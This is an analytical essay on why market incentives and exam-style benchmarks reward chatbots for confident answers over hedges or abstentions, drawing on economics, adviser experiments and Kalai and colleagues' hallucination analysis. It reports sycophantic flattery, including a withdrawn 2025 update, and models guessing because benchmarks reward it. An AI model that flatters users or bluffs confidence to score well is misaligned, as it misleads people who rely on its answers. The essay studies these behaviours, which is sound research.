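Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) why an honest company that tells customers about its rivals' flaws can still fail to win them over. Their argument concerns products with an obvious price and a hidden one, such as a cheap printer that needs expensive ink.

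Suppose a hotel room costs $100 a night to provide. Guests who don't think about extras run up charges that earn the hotel $20, so competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. A rival charges the full $100, sells its extras at cost and explains to travellers how other hotels make their money. A traveller who understands the explanation can book the $80 room, spend $10 worth of effort avoiding the extras, and still save $10 compared with the rival's price. The rival therefore spends money educating customers who then book elsewhere. The $80 price can last as long as hotels earn enough from unaware guests to cover their losses on informed ones.

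Something similar could happen with chatbots. A company that teaches people how often language models err may gain nothing from it, because those people may keep the free, fluent product they already have and check the important answers themselves. The analogy is weaker in one respect: hotels earn money directly from unaware guests, whereas a chatbot company earns nothing from a false answer itself and only saves the cost of preventing it. And if the honest company's product does make fewer errors, some of the people it educates will have a reason to switch to it. Gabaix and Laibson's argument therefore better explains why companies stay silent about flaws that all chatbots share than why they would stay silent about a flaw that one company has fixed.

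### A worked illustration

In a hypothetical example, two products receive the same 100 questions. Product A answers all of them and gets 20 wrong. Product B answers 75, gets 5 wrong and declines the other 25. Users gain 1 unit of value from each answer they believe, whether or not it is true. They lose 4 units in wasted time or damage from each error they notice, and 0.2 units in annoyance from each refusal.

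Let *d* be the share of errors that users notice. Users of A believe 100 − 20*d* answers and lose 4 × 20*d* on the errors they notice, so A seems to them to be worth 100 − 100*d*. Users of B believe 75 − 5*d* answers and lose 20*d* on the errors they notice and 5 on refusals, so B seems to them to be worth 70 − 25*d*.

| Share of errors noticed | A seems worth | B seems worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 70 |
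| 20% | 80 | 65 |
| 40% | 60 | 60 |
| 60% | 40 | 55 |
| 100% | 0 | 45 |

Version A seems better than version B whenever users notice fewer than 40% of errors. When every error is counted, A is worth 0 and B is worth 45. A company that kept the version its customers preferred could therefore sell the worse product.

The 40% threshold depends on the stakes. If the penalty for a noticed error is *c* instead of 4, the threshold becomes 2/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 9, as for errors in a legal filing, users would need to notice only 20% of errors to prefer B. If the penalty is less than 1, as it might be in a pub quiz, A is better even when users notice every error. People who dislike refusals are therefore not always mistaken. But one product serves both the quiz player and the lawyer, and nobody has a good general estimate of *d*. Experiments with competing advisers give some idea of how people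 choose when they can't see every error.

### What each source of revenue rewards

Most people use ChatGPT for free, and OpenAI reports its success partly by counting users. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026) reports more than 1 billion weekly active users. That figure includes everyone who used ChatGPT during the week, whether or not the answers were right. An unnoticed error doesn't lower it, but a refusal may, if the user tries a competitor. Short user tests also miss errors that users don't notice. The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had done well with the users who tried it before launch. Free use also gives a company a reason to keep each answer cheap, since every extra check costs money that the user doesn't pay.

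Subscription revenue depends on renewals. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 50 million paying consumers and 900 million weekly users, so about one user in 18 paid. A subscriber pays the same flat fee for ten questions a month as for a thousand, so the company earns nothing from an additional answer. It needs the customer to feel after a month that the product was worth the money. Someone who uses a chatbot at work every day has more chances to notice its errors than an occasional user does, so subscriptions should reward accuracy somewhat more than free use does. Subscriptions also let a company sell reliability as an upgrade. The best argument for upgrading would be the free version's error rate, which the company has reasons not to advertise.

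Advertising in ChatGPT began in February 2026 and has grown quickly. OpenAI put its annualized ad revenue (recent revenue converted into a yearly rate) at $1 billion at the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the company's chief financial officer put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November. A rate measured just after a shopping peak may not last. For comparison, 50 million subscribers at $20 a month would bring in $12 billion a year, although some customers are on cheaper plans. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, and the ads now run in more than 80 countries.

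The obvious worry is that advertisers will buy favourable answers. OpenAI promised in January 2026 that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a two-part ad system, in which a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation and an auction decides which ads appear. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that this system runs separately from the one that writes the reply, so that a delay in one doesn't hold up the other.

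Separate systems can keep an advertiser out of the text of an answer, but they don't remove the company's interest in being trusted. OpenAI's August announcement inviting businesses to buy ads has a section headed "Where decisions take shape", which describes people who come to ChatGPT to choose business software or plan a renovation. Advertisers will pay more to reach people who decide in the chat window, and people do that only if they trust what they read there.

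It is less clear that advertising favours confident answers in particular. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, the founders of Google, pointed out in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) that the better a search engine is, the fewer ads people need to find what they want. A complete, assured answer may leave the user no reason to click on anything, while a tentative one may send the user to a seller. Advertisers also measure their results. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that days before OpenAI's announcement, advertising agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results from the ads.

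Google has run ads in its AI Overviews since October 2024. In May 2025 it extended them to desktop computers and began testing them in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that year that AI Overviews earned money at about the same rate as ordinary search. Google could therefore put a generated answer above the list of links without losing revenue. In January 2026, however, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, said there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app. Anthropic went further the next month and promised to keep Claude free of ads. It argued that advertising would give it an incentive to maximise the time people spend with the product, even when that does not help them.

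Software developers usually pay for each token that a model reads or writes. At $10 per million tokens, a 500-token answer brings in half a cent and a 20-token refusal a fiftieth of a cent. This pricing discourages refusals, but it doesn't discourage hedges, which add tokens, or long reasoning, which companies also bill for. It also makes the token count a credence good. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so a provider could report a longer split than the model produced and the customer couldn't tell. The paper shows that this is possible and profitable, but not that companies do it. It considers the risk greatest with small providers, which have less reputation to lose, and suggests charging by the character instead.

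Enterprise contracts come closest to meeting the conditions under which competition works. A bank can write 1,000 questions to which it knows the answers, run several models on them and count the errors, which raises *d* to nearly 100% for those tasks. Large contracts justify the effort, and Anthropic announced in February 2026 that more than 500 customers were each spending over $1 million a year. But the managers who sign a contract are often not the employees who use the product, and some enterprises buy for reasons other than accuracy, as the Florida hospital did when it bought Watson for marketing.

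Claims about expertise also reach investors. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion, not counting the new money, and Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. These valuations make sense only if AI systems eventually do much of the work that firms now pay skilled people to do, which gives executives a reason to talk about PhD-level experts even if no customer asks for one. This link is an inference from the size of the sums, since no published document shows a company changing its product's tone to please investors. Large investments also let a company lose money on careful answers for years.

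### Would honesty drive users away?

Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, made the commercial argument most directly in a September 2025 article for The Conversation, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. He was responding to a proposal by Kalai and colleagues that tests penalise wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance. Xing accepted their mathematics but did not share their optimism. He wrote that users accustomed to confident answers would probably abandon ChatGPT quickly if it answered "I don't know" to even 30% of questions.

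Xing's other argument was about cost. A model that estimates its own uncertainty has to consider several possible answers, which takes more computing than producing one. Xing thought the expense worthwhile in fields such as chip design, finance and medicine, where errors are very costly, but prohibitive for consumer products that people expect to reply instantly. He concluded that hallucinations would persist in those products until the incentives changed.

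Xing's evidence about users is an observation from an air-quality monitoring project in Salt Lake City. People engaged less with the display when it marked its readings as uncertain than when it showed confident readings, even if those later proved wrong. The example shows people turning away from honest uncertainty, but Xing gives no figures, and someone glancing at a pollution display has less at stake than someone asking about a medicine.

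The 30% figure is a conjecture. Xing attributes it to the analysis of uncertain facts by Kalai and colleagues, but their calculation concerns facts, such as birthdays, that appear rarely in the training text, not the share of questions ChatGPT would have to decline in ordinary use. No company appears to have published a test of the prediction that users would leave, though one could easily test it by giving some users a version that abstains more often and counting how many return.

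Later evidence is suggestive at best. OpenAI had already released a model that abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions, and ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to more than 1 billion by the following August. This growth doesn't refute Xing. SimpleQA consists of questions chosen because models found them hard, and ChatGPT can now look up many of the answers on the web, so most users may never have noticed any change.

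His scenario leaves out web search and treats a refusal as the only alternative to a guess. Suppose product B in the illustration could look up 15 of the 25 answers it would otherwise decline to give, and got them right. It would then seem to be worth 88 − 25*d*, and users would prefer it to A once they noticed 16% of errors, rather than the 40% needed without search. A could add search too, but then both products would improve by checking facts instead of by sounding sure.

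The argument about cost holds up less well. When Xing wrote, a leading way to detect guesses was to ask a model the same question about ten times and check whether the answers agreed in meaning, as Farquhar and colleagues did in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). This multiplies the cost roughly tenfold. But Kossen and colleagues had already shown in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) that a small additional program could get much of the same information from the model's internal state while it wrote a single answer, at almost no extra cost.

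Computing has also become far cheaper. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Xing anticipated this reply, correctly noting that a model that checks itself would still cost more than one that guesses. That difference would matter to a company competing on price. But AI companies already pay for reasoning models that generate thousands of tokens before answering a hard question, so the extra expense is not prohibitive when they expect customers to value the result. They have used the extra computing mainly to get more answers right. Whether they will also use it to tell users which answers are doubtful depends on the stronger half of Xing's argument, his claim about demand.

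### Forces that favour accuracy

The risk of losing users after an error can discipline a company even without legal penalties. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) analyses a market in which firms buy answers from AI developers, check them to some degree and resell them. Customers can't see how much checking a firm does, but they leave for good after a hallucination. Firms check nothing if they care only about today's sale, but they do check if they care enough about future sales, and they check more when more of their customers have a lot to lose. In a numerical example, firms also switch to a more expensive and more accurate language model once such customers make up about a quarter of the market. Law and medicine should therefore get more reliable products than entertainment, at higher prices.

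The result depends on customers noticing every hallucination. If they noticed only one in five, the threat of losing them would be roughly a fifth as strong, and firms would check less. Iyidogan and Ozkes show how reputation would work for experience goods, but it is still unclear how many answers are experience goods.

Outsiders can narrow the gap by finding errors on users' behalf. A journalist who publishes a chatbot's false answer about an election can warn thousands of people who might have believed it. Published tests can also help a newcomer with a better product. Dranove and Jin mention the common view that good reviews in the magazine *Consumer Reports* were critical to the success of Japanese carmakers in America in the 1970s. Whether chatbot tests can help in these ways depends on whether they resemble the questions people ask and whether they penalise confident errors, which many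 benchmarks do not.

Making companies liable for users' losses would give them a reason to prevent errors that never show up in satisfaction scores. A user may not realise that a chatbot's tax advice was wrong until a penalty arrives, but by then the loss is large enough to trace and perhaps to sue over. Small losses and those that no one traces to a chatbot would still go uncompensated, and a company might respond to liability by refusing to answer useful medical or legal questions altogether.

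Insurers have begun to price the risk of AI errors or decline to cover it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. A firm without cover must pay for its chatbot's mistakes, which gives it a reason to demand evidence of reliability from the developer. By contrast, Armilla, which assesses AI systems, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025 that pays out when a system performs worse than it did when first assessed, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The insurer needs to know the system's initial error rate to write such a policy, and advertisements for chatbots usually omit that figure.

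## Experiments on people who receive confident answers

Wei Xing predicted that users would abandon a chatbot that often admits ignorance. Psychologists tested similar claims about human advisers years before ChatGPT existed, and in some of their experiments people bought the advice. Researchers studying chatbots more often ask people what they think of an answer than whether they would pay for it.

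### Advisers who compete for clients

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which some participants tried to sell advice to others. Advisers overstated their confidence both in an experiment where they competed for customers and in one where each was paired with a customer, and doing so helped them sell. They exaggerated more when they competed, and the same effect appeared in a further experiment where some advisers were better than others.

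Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence* quotes a *New Scientist* report on what appears to be the same research. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weight from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four advisers. They could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, so advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this caution. The escalation disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse the advice of a single adviser.

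*Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2023) describes a similar "arms race" among politicians, who try to display more confidence than their rivals. The advice market experiment closely parallels the commercial explanation of chatbots' tone, because the advisers learned from their sales that exaggeration worked. But the buyers had little except confidence to judge advisers by, whereas someone choosing a chatbot also knows its price and its maker's reputation, and has often used it for months.

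### When clients find out

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, used the same guessing task to find out what happens when a confident adviser is wrong. They invented advisers who claimed either about 95% or about 30% confidence, and who were either right about every photograph or wrong about every one. In the first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, learned the true weight after each of five guesses and later rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale. Among advisers who were wrong, the confident one scored well below the hesitant one (2.23 against 2.84). Among accurate advisers, the confident one scored slightly higher (4.00 against 3.67).

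The second experiment, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could discover the adviser's errors. One group was told whether the adviser had been right, another was never told, and a third could find out by giving up a ticket in a lottery for a $100 prize. Even a perfect guess earned only two tickets. The table shows how far participants moved their own estimates toward the advice, where 100% means they adopted it completely.

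| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| Costs one ticket | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Confident advisers were therefore more persuasive when checking was costly or impossible. Without feedback, accurate advisers were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones.

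People who received no feedback rated the confident, accurate adviser less credible than did those who had seen the same adviser proved right (3.54 versus 4.41), but both groups followed the advice to about the same extent. Chatbot users who say in surveys that they distrust AI may likewise follow its answers.

Confidence also discouraged checking. Participants with a confident adviser bought feedback 13% of the time when it was available, compared with 32% for those with a hesitant adviser. In the earlier illustration of two chatbots, users noticed a fixed share of errors. These results suggest that a seller can lower that share by making its chatbot sound sure, which would give the chatbot that guesses a further advantage.

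How an adviser expresses confidence matters too. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked 444 people to choose a partner for a task of reading emotions from faces, with a chance to win $50. One candidate was confident and the other cautious. Some participants read the candidates' predictions of their own scores, and others watched videos of the candidates talking about their backgrounds. In the videos, the confident candidate had a relaxed posture and a firm voice but made no claim about the task.

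At first, 68% of the readers and 69% of the viewers chose the confident candidate. After everyone learned that both candidates had scored below average, 60% of the readers chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of the viewers still chose the confident one. A repeat with a different task gave the same result. Tenney and colleagues argue that a confident manner leaves room for denial because the candidate never promised a good score. When they tied the manner clearly to a claim that could turn out false, it no longer protected the candidate.

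A chatbot can convey confidence through its tone, much as a person does through posture. If it writes "I'm 95% sure", users can hold that claim against it, whereas a detailed answer in a brisk tone states no level of confidence. If Tenney and colleagues' explanation carries over, the brisk chatbot would lose less credibility after an error. However, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people lost confidence in a forecasting algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Users may therefore forgive a chatbot less readily than a person, provided they notice its errors.

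### What users believe about a model's answers

Researchers can calculate a language model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this confidence with users' beliefs. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025.

The researchers chose 350 multiple-choice questions each for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They chose 336 trivia questions for GPT-4o mini. For multiple choice, they measured a model's internal confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it picked. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Then 301 Americans each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, but not its internal confidence,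 and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations and overestimated how often the answers were right. For GPT-3.5, the calibration error of their estimates was about 29 percentage points. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than other participants.

The choice of questions may account for some of this overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% right. Participants who expected the accuracy they knew from ordinary use would have guessed too high even if they had judged every explanation sensibly.

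Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right answer and one wrong answer were compared at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time, while participants' estimates were higher for it only 59 to 60% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. The models' probabilities contained useful information about errors, but most of it did not reach participants.

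For the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of varying length that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and some replies contained only the answer and one of these phrases. Participants' belief in the answers rose with each step in stated certainty. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A company that makes its chatbot's answers longer may therefore, even unintentionally, make them more convincing without making them more accurate.

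Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, though they did not build a chatbot that did this. Participants had seen the different wordings in random combinations with the questions, so the researchers could keep only the judgements where the wording happened to match the confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In this subset, participants' beliefs were closer to the models' accuracy, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than readers of the ordinary explanations had. People who saw such hedges every day might learn to use them even better, or might stop reading them.

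The matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. They could tell from an honest hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they did not know the subject well enough to find a better one.

### First-person hedges

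Hedges are more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them consult any source they liked. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from an invented AI search engine that was right on only half the questions. For one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

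Participants who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than those who saw none. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to less overreliance on wrong answers, although some overreliance remained. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

The hedges improved people's answers even though the researchers had placed them at random on the model's right and wrong answers. They may have worked as a general reminder to check. But they also lowered people's confidence in the product, so a company that tracked only confidence would have removed them.

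Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which now presents first-person hedges in its design guidance as a way to reduce overreliance. Microsoft warns that such measures can backfire and tells developers to test them with a product's users. Sunnie Kim and colleagues later tested other features in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

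Small changes in wording may also matter. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% and "I am certain it's" 96%. These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Some of the smaller differences may therefore be noise, but the gap between hedges and expressions of certainty is far too large to be explained that way.

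### The same words in other languages

Most of these studies used English, and speakers of other languages hedge differently. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". For each question, they chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

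The researchers separately measured how often models were wrong when they used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure it is". Multiplying this error rate by the share of people who relied on strong wording gives an estimate of how often a strongly worded answer would mislead someone. The table gives the figures for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Language | Reliance on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Estimated overreliance |
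|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the estimates ranged from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese. All of these figures are rough, because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. They also cover only strongly worded answers, and GPT-4o hedged 59% of its Japanese answers. Those hedges gave less protection than they would have in English, because the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. A company that tested its hedges only on English speakers could therefore misjudge their effect in other languages.

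### Flattery and the wish to return

None of these chatbot experiments measured whether people would use the chatbot again. Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked about this directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, although they studied flattery rather than confidence. Their two experiments involved 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or did not.

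People who received flattering answers became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated those answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers also tested whether some kinds of people were more susceptible. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found only that flattery did more to convince people with favourable attitudes to AI that they had been right. Age, gender and personality did not reliably change its effect on willingness to use the chatbot again.

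The result matters for the commercial explanation mainly because people preferred the product that arguably served them worse. OpenAI had a similar experience with the sycophantic update it withdrew in 2025. But flattery and confidence are different, since a chatbot can agree with someone hesitantly or contradict them confidently. People may enjoy hearing that they are right without caring how certain the chatbot sounds about a tax rule. Participants also only said they were willing to return, and people often don't do what they say they will.

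### Users who prefer some doubt

In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), Zhengtao Xu, Tianqi Song and Yi-Chieh Lee had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with AI assistance. Participants trusted the AI more, were more satisfied and performed better when its advice expressed medium uncertainty than when it sounded very sure or very unsure. If this result holds more widely, a company that cares only about satisfaction would still have a reason to add some hedges, though not necessarily to the answers most likely to be wrong.

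The preference for confident advisers may depend on the person. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappeared when the situation was highly certain. Reflective people may take a sure answer to an uncertain question as a sign that the adviser has missed something. A company selling to such customers would gain less from a confident tone.

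Accurate hedges can also increase trust. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Radensky and colleagues in which a music recommendation chatbot signalled its confidence through wording and colour. Trust rose most when the signals were accurate, and this did not encourage overreliance.

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues had people bet repeatedly on whether an AI system's answers were right. A few answers with misleading confidence scores were enough to damage trust, which recovered only slowly. Participants learned the outcome of each bet, so the result agrees with what Sah and colleagues found when feedback was free, but it offers little reassurance about questions whose answers users never check.

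These studies count against the idea that people always prefer the most confident answer, but they do not fully support Xing's critics. Xing's prediction was about refusals, and a chatbot that says "probably" still gives an answer.

### From paid tasks to daily use

Short online experiments are good at isolating the effect of wording, because researchers can assign it at random and keep everything else the same, but they are poor at measuring customer loyalty. Steyvers and colleagues paid each participant $5 or $8 to finish the session, so an annoying answer could not drive anyone to a competitor. Subscribers can cancel, and they might do so because they dislike hedges or because they just lost money on a confident mistake.

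Paid participants also lose little by trusting a wrong answer. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) studied game show contestants, who played in public for much larger sums. Laboratory studies usually find that people give advice too little weight, but the contestants gave it relatively high weight and were more likely to ask for it when the stakes were higher. Their estimates did not improve much on average. If chatbot users behave similarly, laboratory studies may understate how far people follow advice on important decisions. The contestants may have accepted the advice more readily because they had asked for it, but people who consult a chatbot have also asked for its advice.

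Experiments also expose people to far more errors than a good chatbot does. The invented search engine was wrong half the time, while OpenAI found major errors in about 5 to 12% of GPT-5's answers to typical questions. A general habit of doubt that helps when half the answers are wrong mostly wastes time when only one in 20 is.

Experience with a model changes how people respond to the same words. *Rel-A.I* (2024) found that the share of people who relied on a phrase such as "I'm pretty sure it's" varied by up to 20% with the context, including their earlier interactions with the model. A single session cannot show how much people will rely on such phrases after a year of daily use.

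Records of real incidents cover longer periods than experiments, but they include only the errors that somebody noticed and reported. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,339 reported AI incidents, most of which may not have involved chatbots. Reports of overreliance increased between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, but their share of all incidents stayed fairly steady.

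## How scoring and training shape a model's confidence

People tend to follow confident answers that they can't check. This tendency can also shape models, because developers train them partly on people's judgements of answers. These judgements mostly affect how sure a model sounds. Developers also compare models on tests that resemble school exams, and the scores mostly affect whether a model answers or abstains.

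### Errors from error-free text

Kalai and colleagues published the best-known account of the exam problem in September 2025. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version for *Nature*, adds new tests. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the first version, and they blame benchmarks that the whole field uses, a conclusion that suits their employer. But readers can check the argument because most of it is mathematics.

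The first half concerns pretraining, and it starts from a task that is easier than writing: telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are true statements of the kind found in the training text, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take this quiz without any extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. If there are *E* plausible falsehoods, the rule is to mark a statement as true when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and as false otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that

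error rate when writing ≥ 2*q* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *q* is the share of the quiz that the model gets wrong and *V* is the number of true statements. The factor of 2 is there because true and false statements each make up only half of the quiz. The last term, *δ*, measures one kind of miscalibration: how far the model's total probability for the statements it marks as true differs from their real frequency. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

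For example, suppose a model can only state one of the 365 dates on which a certain person could have been born, and the training text never mentions the right one. Then *V* is 1 and *E* is 364. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it marks every date as false. It gets the false half of the quiz right and the true half wrong, so *q* is one half. No date is above the cut-off, so *δ* is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that names a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

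Kalai and colleagues borrowed an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect that plenty of others remain unseen. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which the text repeats constantly. Books and articles fit the pattern less well, since models have often invented references even though web pages and CVs mention most publications several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, so the formula gives only a minimum error rate.

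Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. On a given type of question, a calibrated pretrained model abstains about as often as people do in its training text, even when it has never seen the particular fact.

All of this applies only to a model that has just finished pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucinating entirely by replying "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training can also move a model away from imitating its source text. The mathematics therefore explains why a pretrained model invents birthdays, but not why a finished product still does.

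### Exams that reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", which rewards guessing. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

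Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards that were influential in mid-2025, on subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some less prominent tests reward abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that those tests have little influence while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

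Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a model that has probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average by answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the 30% guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. Answering then pays only above 75% confidence. (The 2025 version prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

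Such penalties can reverse a ranking. The table gives new scores, per 100 questions, for the two OpenAI models compared earlier on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, gave 75 wrong answers, and gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 26.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |
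| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 |

The older model outscores the newer one only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04 points. A model that answered nothing would score 0 and beat both in the last three rows, although neither model was told about the penalties before answering.

The arithmetic shows that developers have an incentive, but there is less evidence that they act on it. Kalai and colleagues plausibly state that developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, model designs and training methods, but they do not report a case in which a changed benchmark led a company to change its model. OpenAI also released the more cautious of its two models despite that incentive.

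Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model guesses a date it doesn't know, but not why it leaves out the hedge. Under such grading, "I'm not certain, but probably 1912" earns the same point as "1912".

### What caution costs on an exam

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They then added a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and are accurate to about one percentage point.

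| Model | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard cut errors by about two thirds in three models and by a third in Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowers a model's accuracy score, by 10 points in the case of Google's model. Most users who need facts would probably welcome that trade, but a company that adopted the safeguard would have to publish the lower score. The safeguard also requires three calls to the model instead of one, though Kalai and colleagues chose it for its simplicity, and other methods are more efficient.

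Without the safeguard, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on about 1%. Each model ran on its default settings, so the comparison wasn't controlled. Still, a difference this large suggests that companies facing similar competition can make quite different choices about guessing.

Kalai and colleagues also told the models how the test would score errors and abstentions. When the penalty for an error was 1, all four scored higher if they knew about it. GPT-5's average score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

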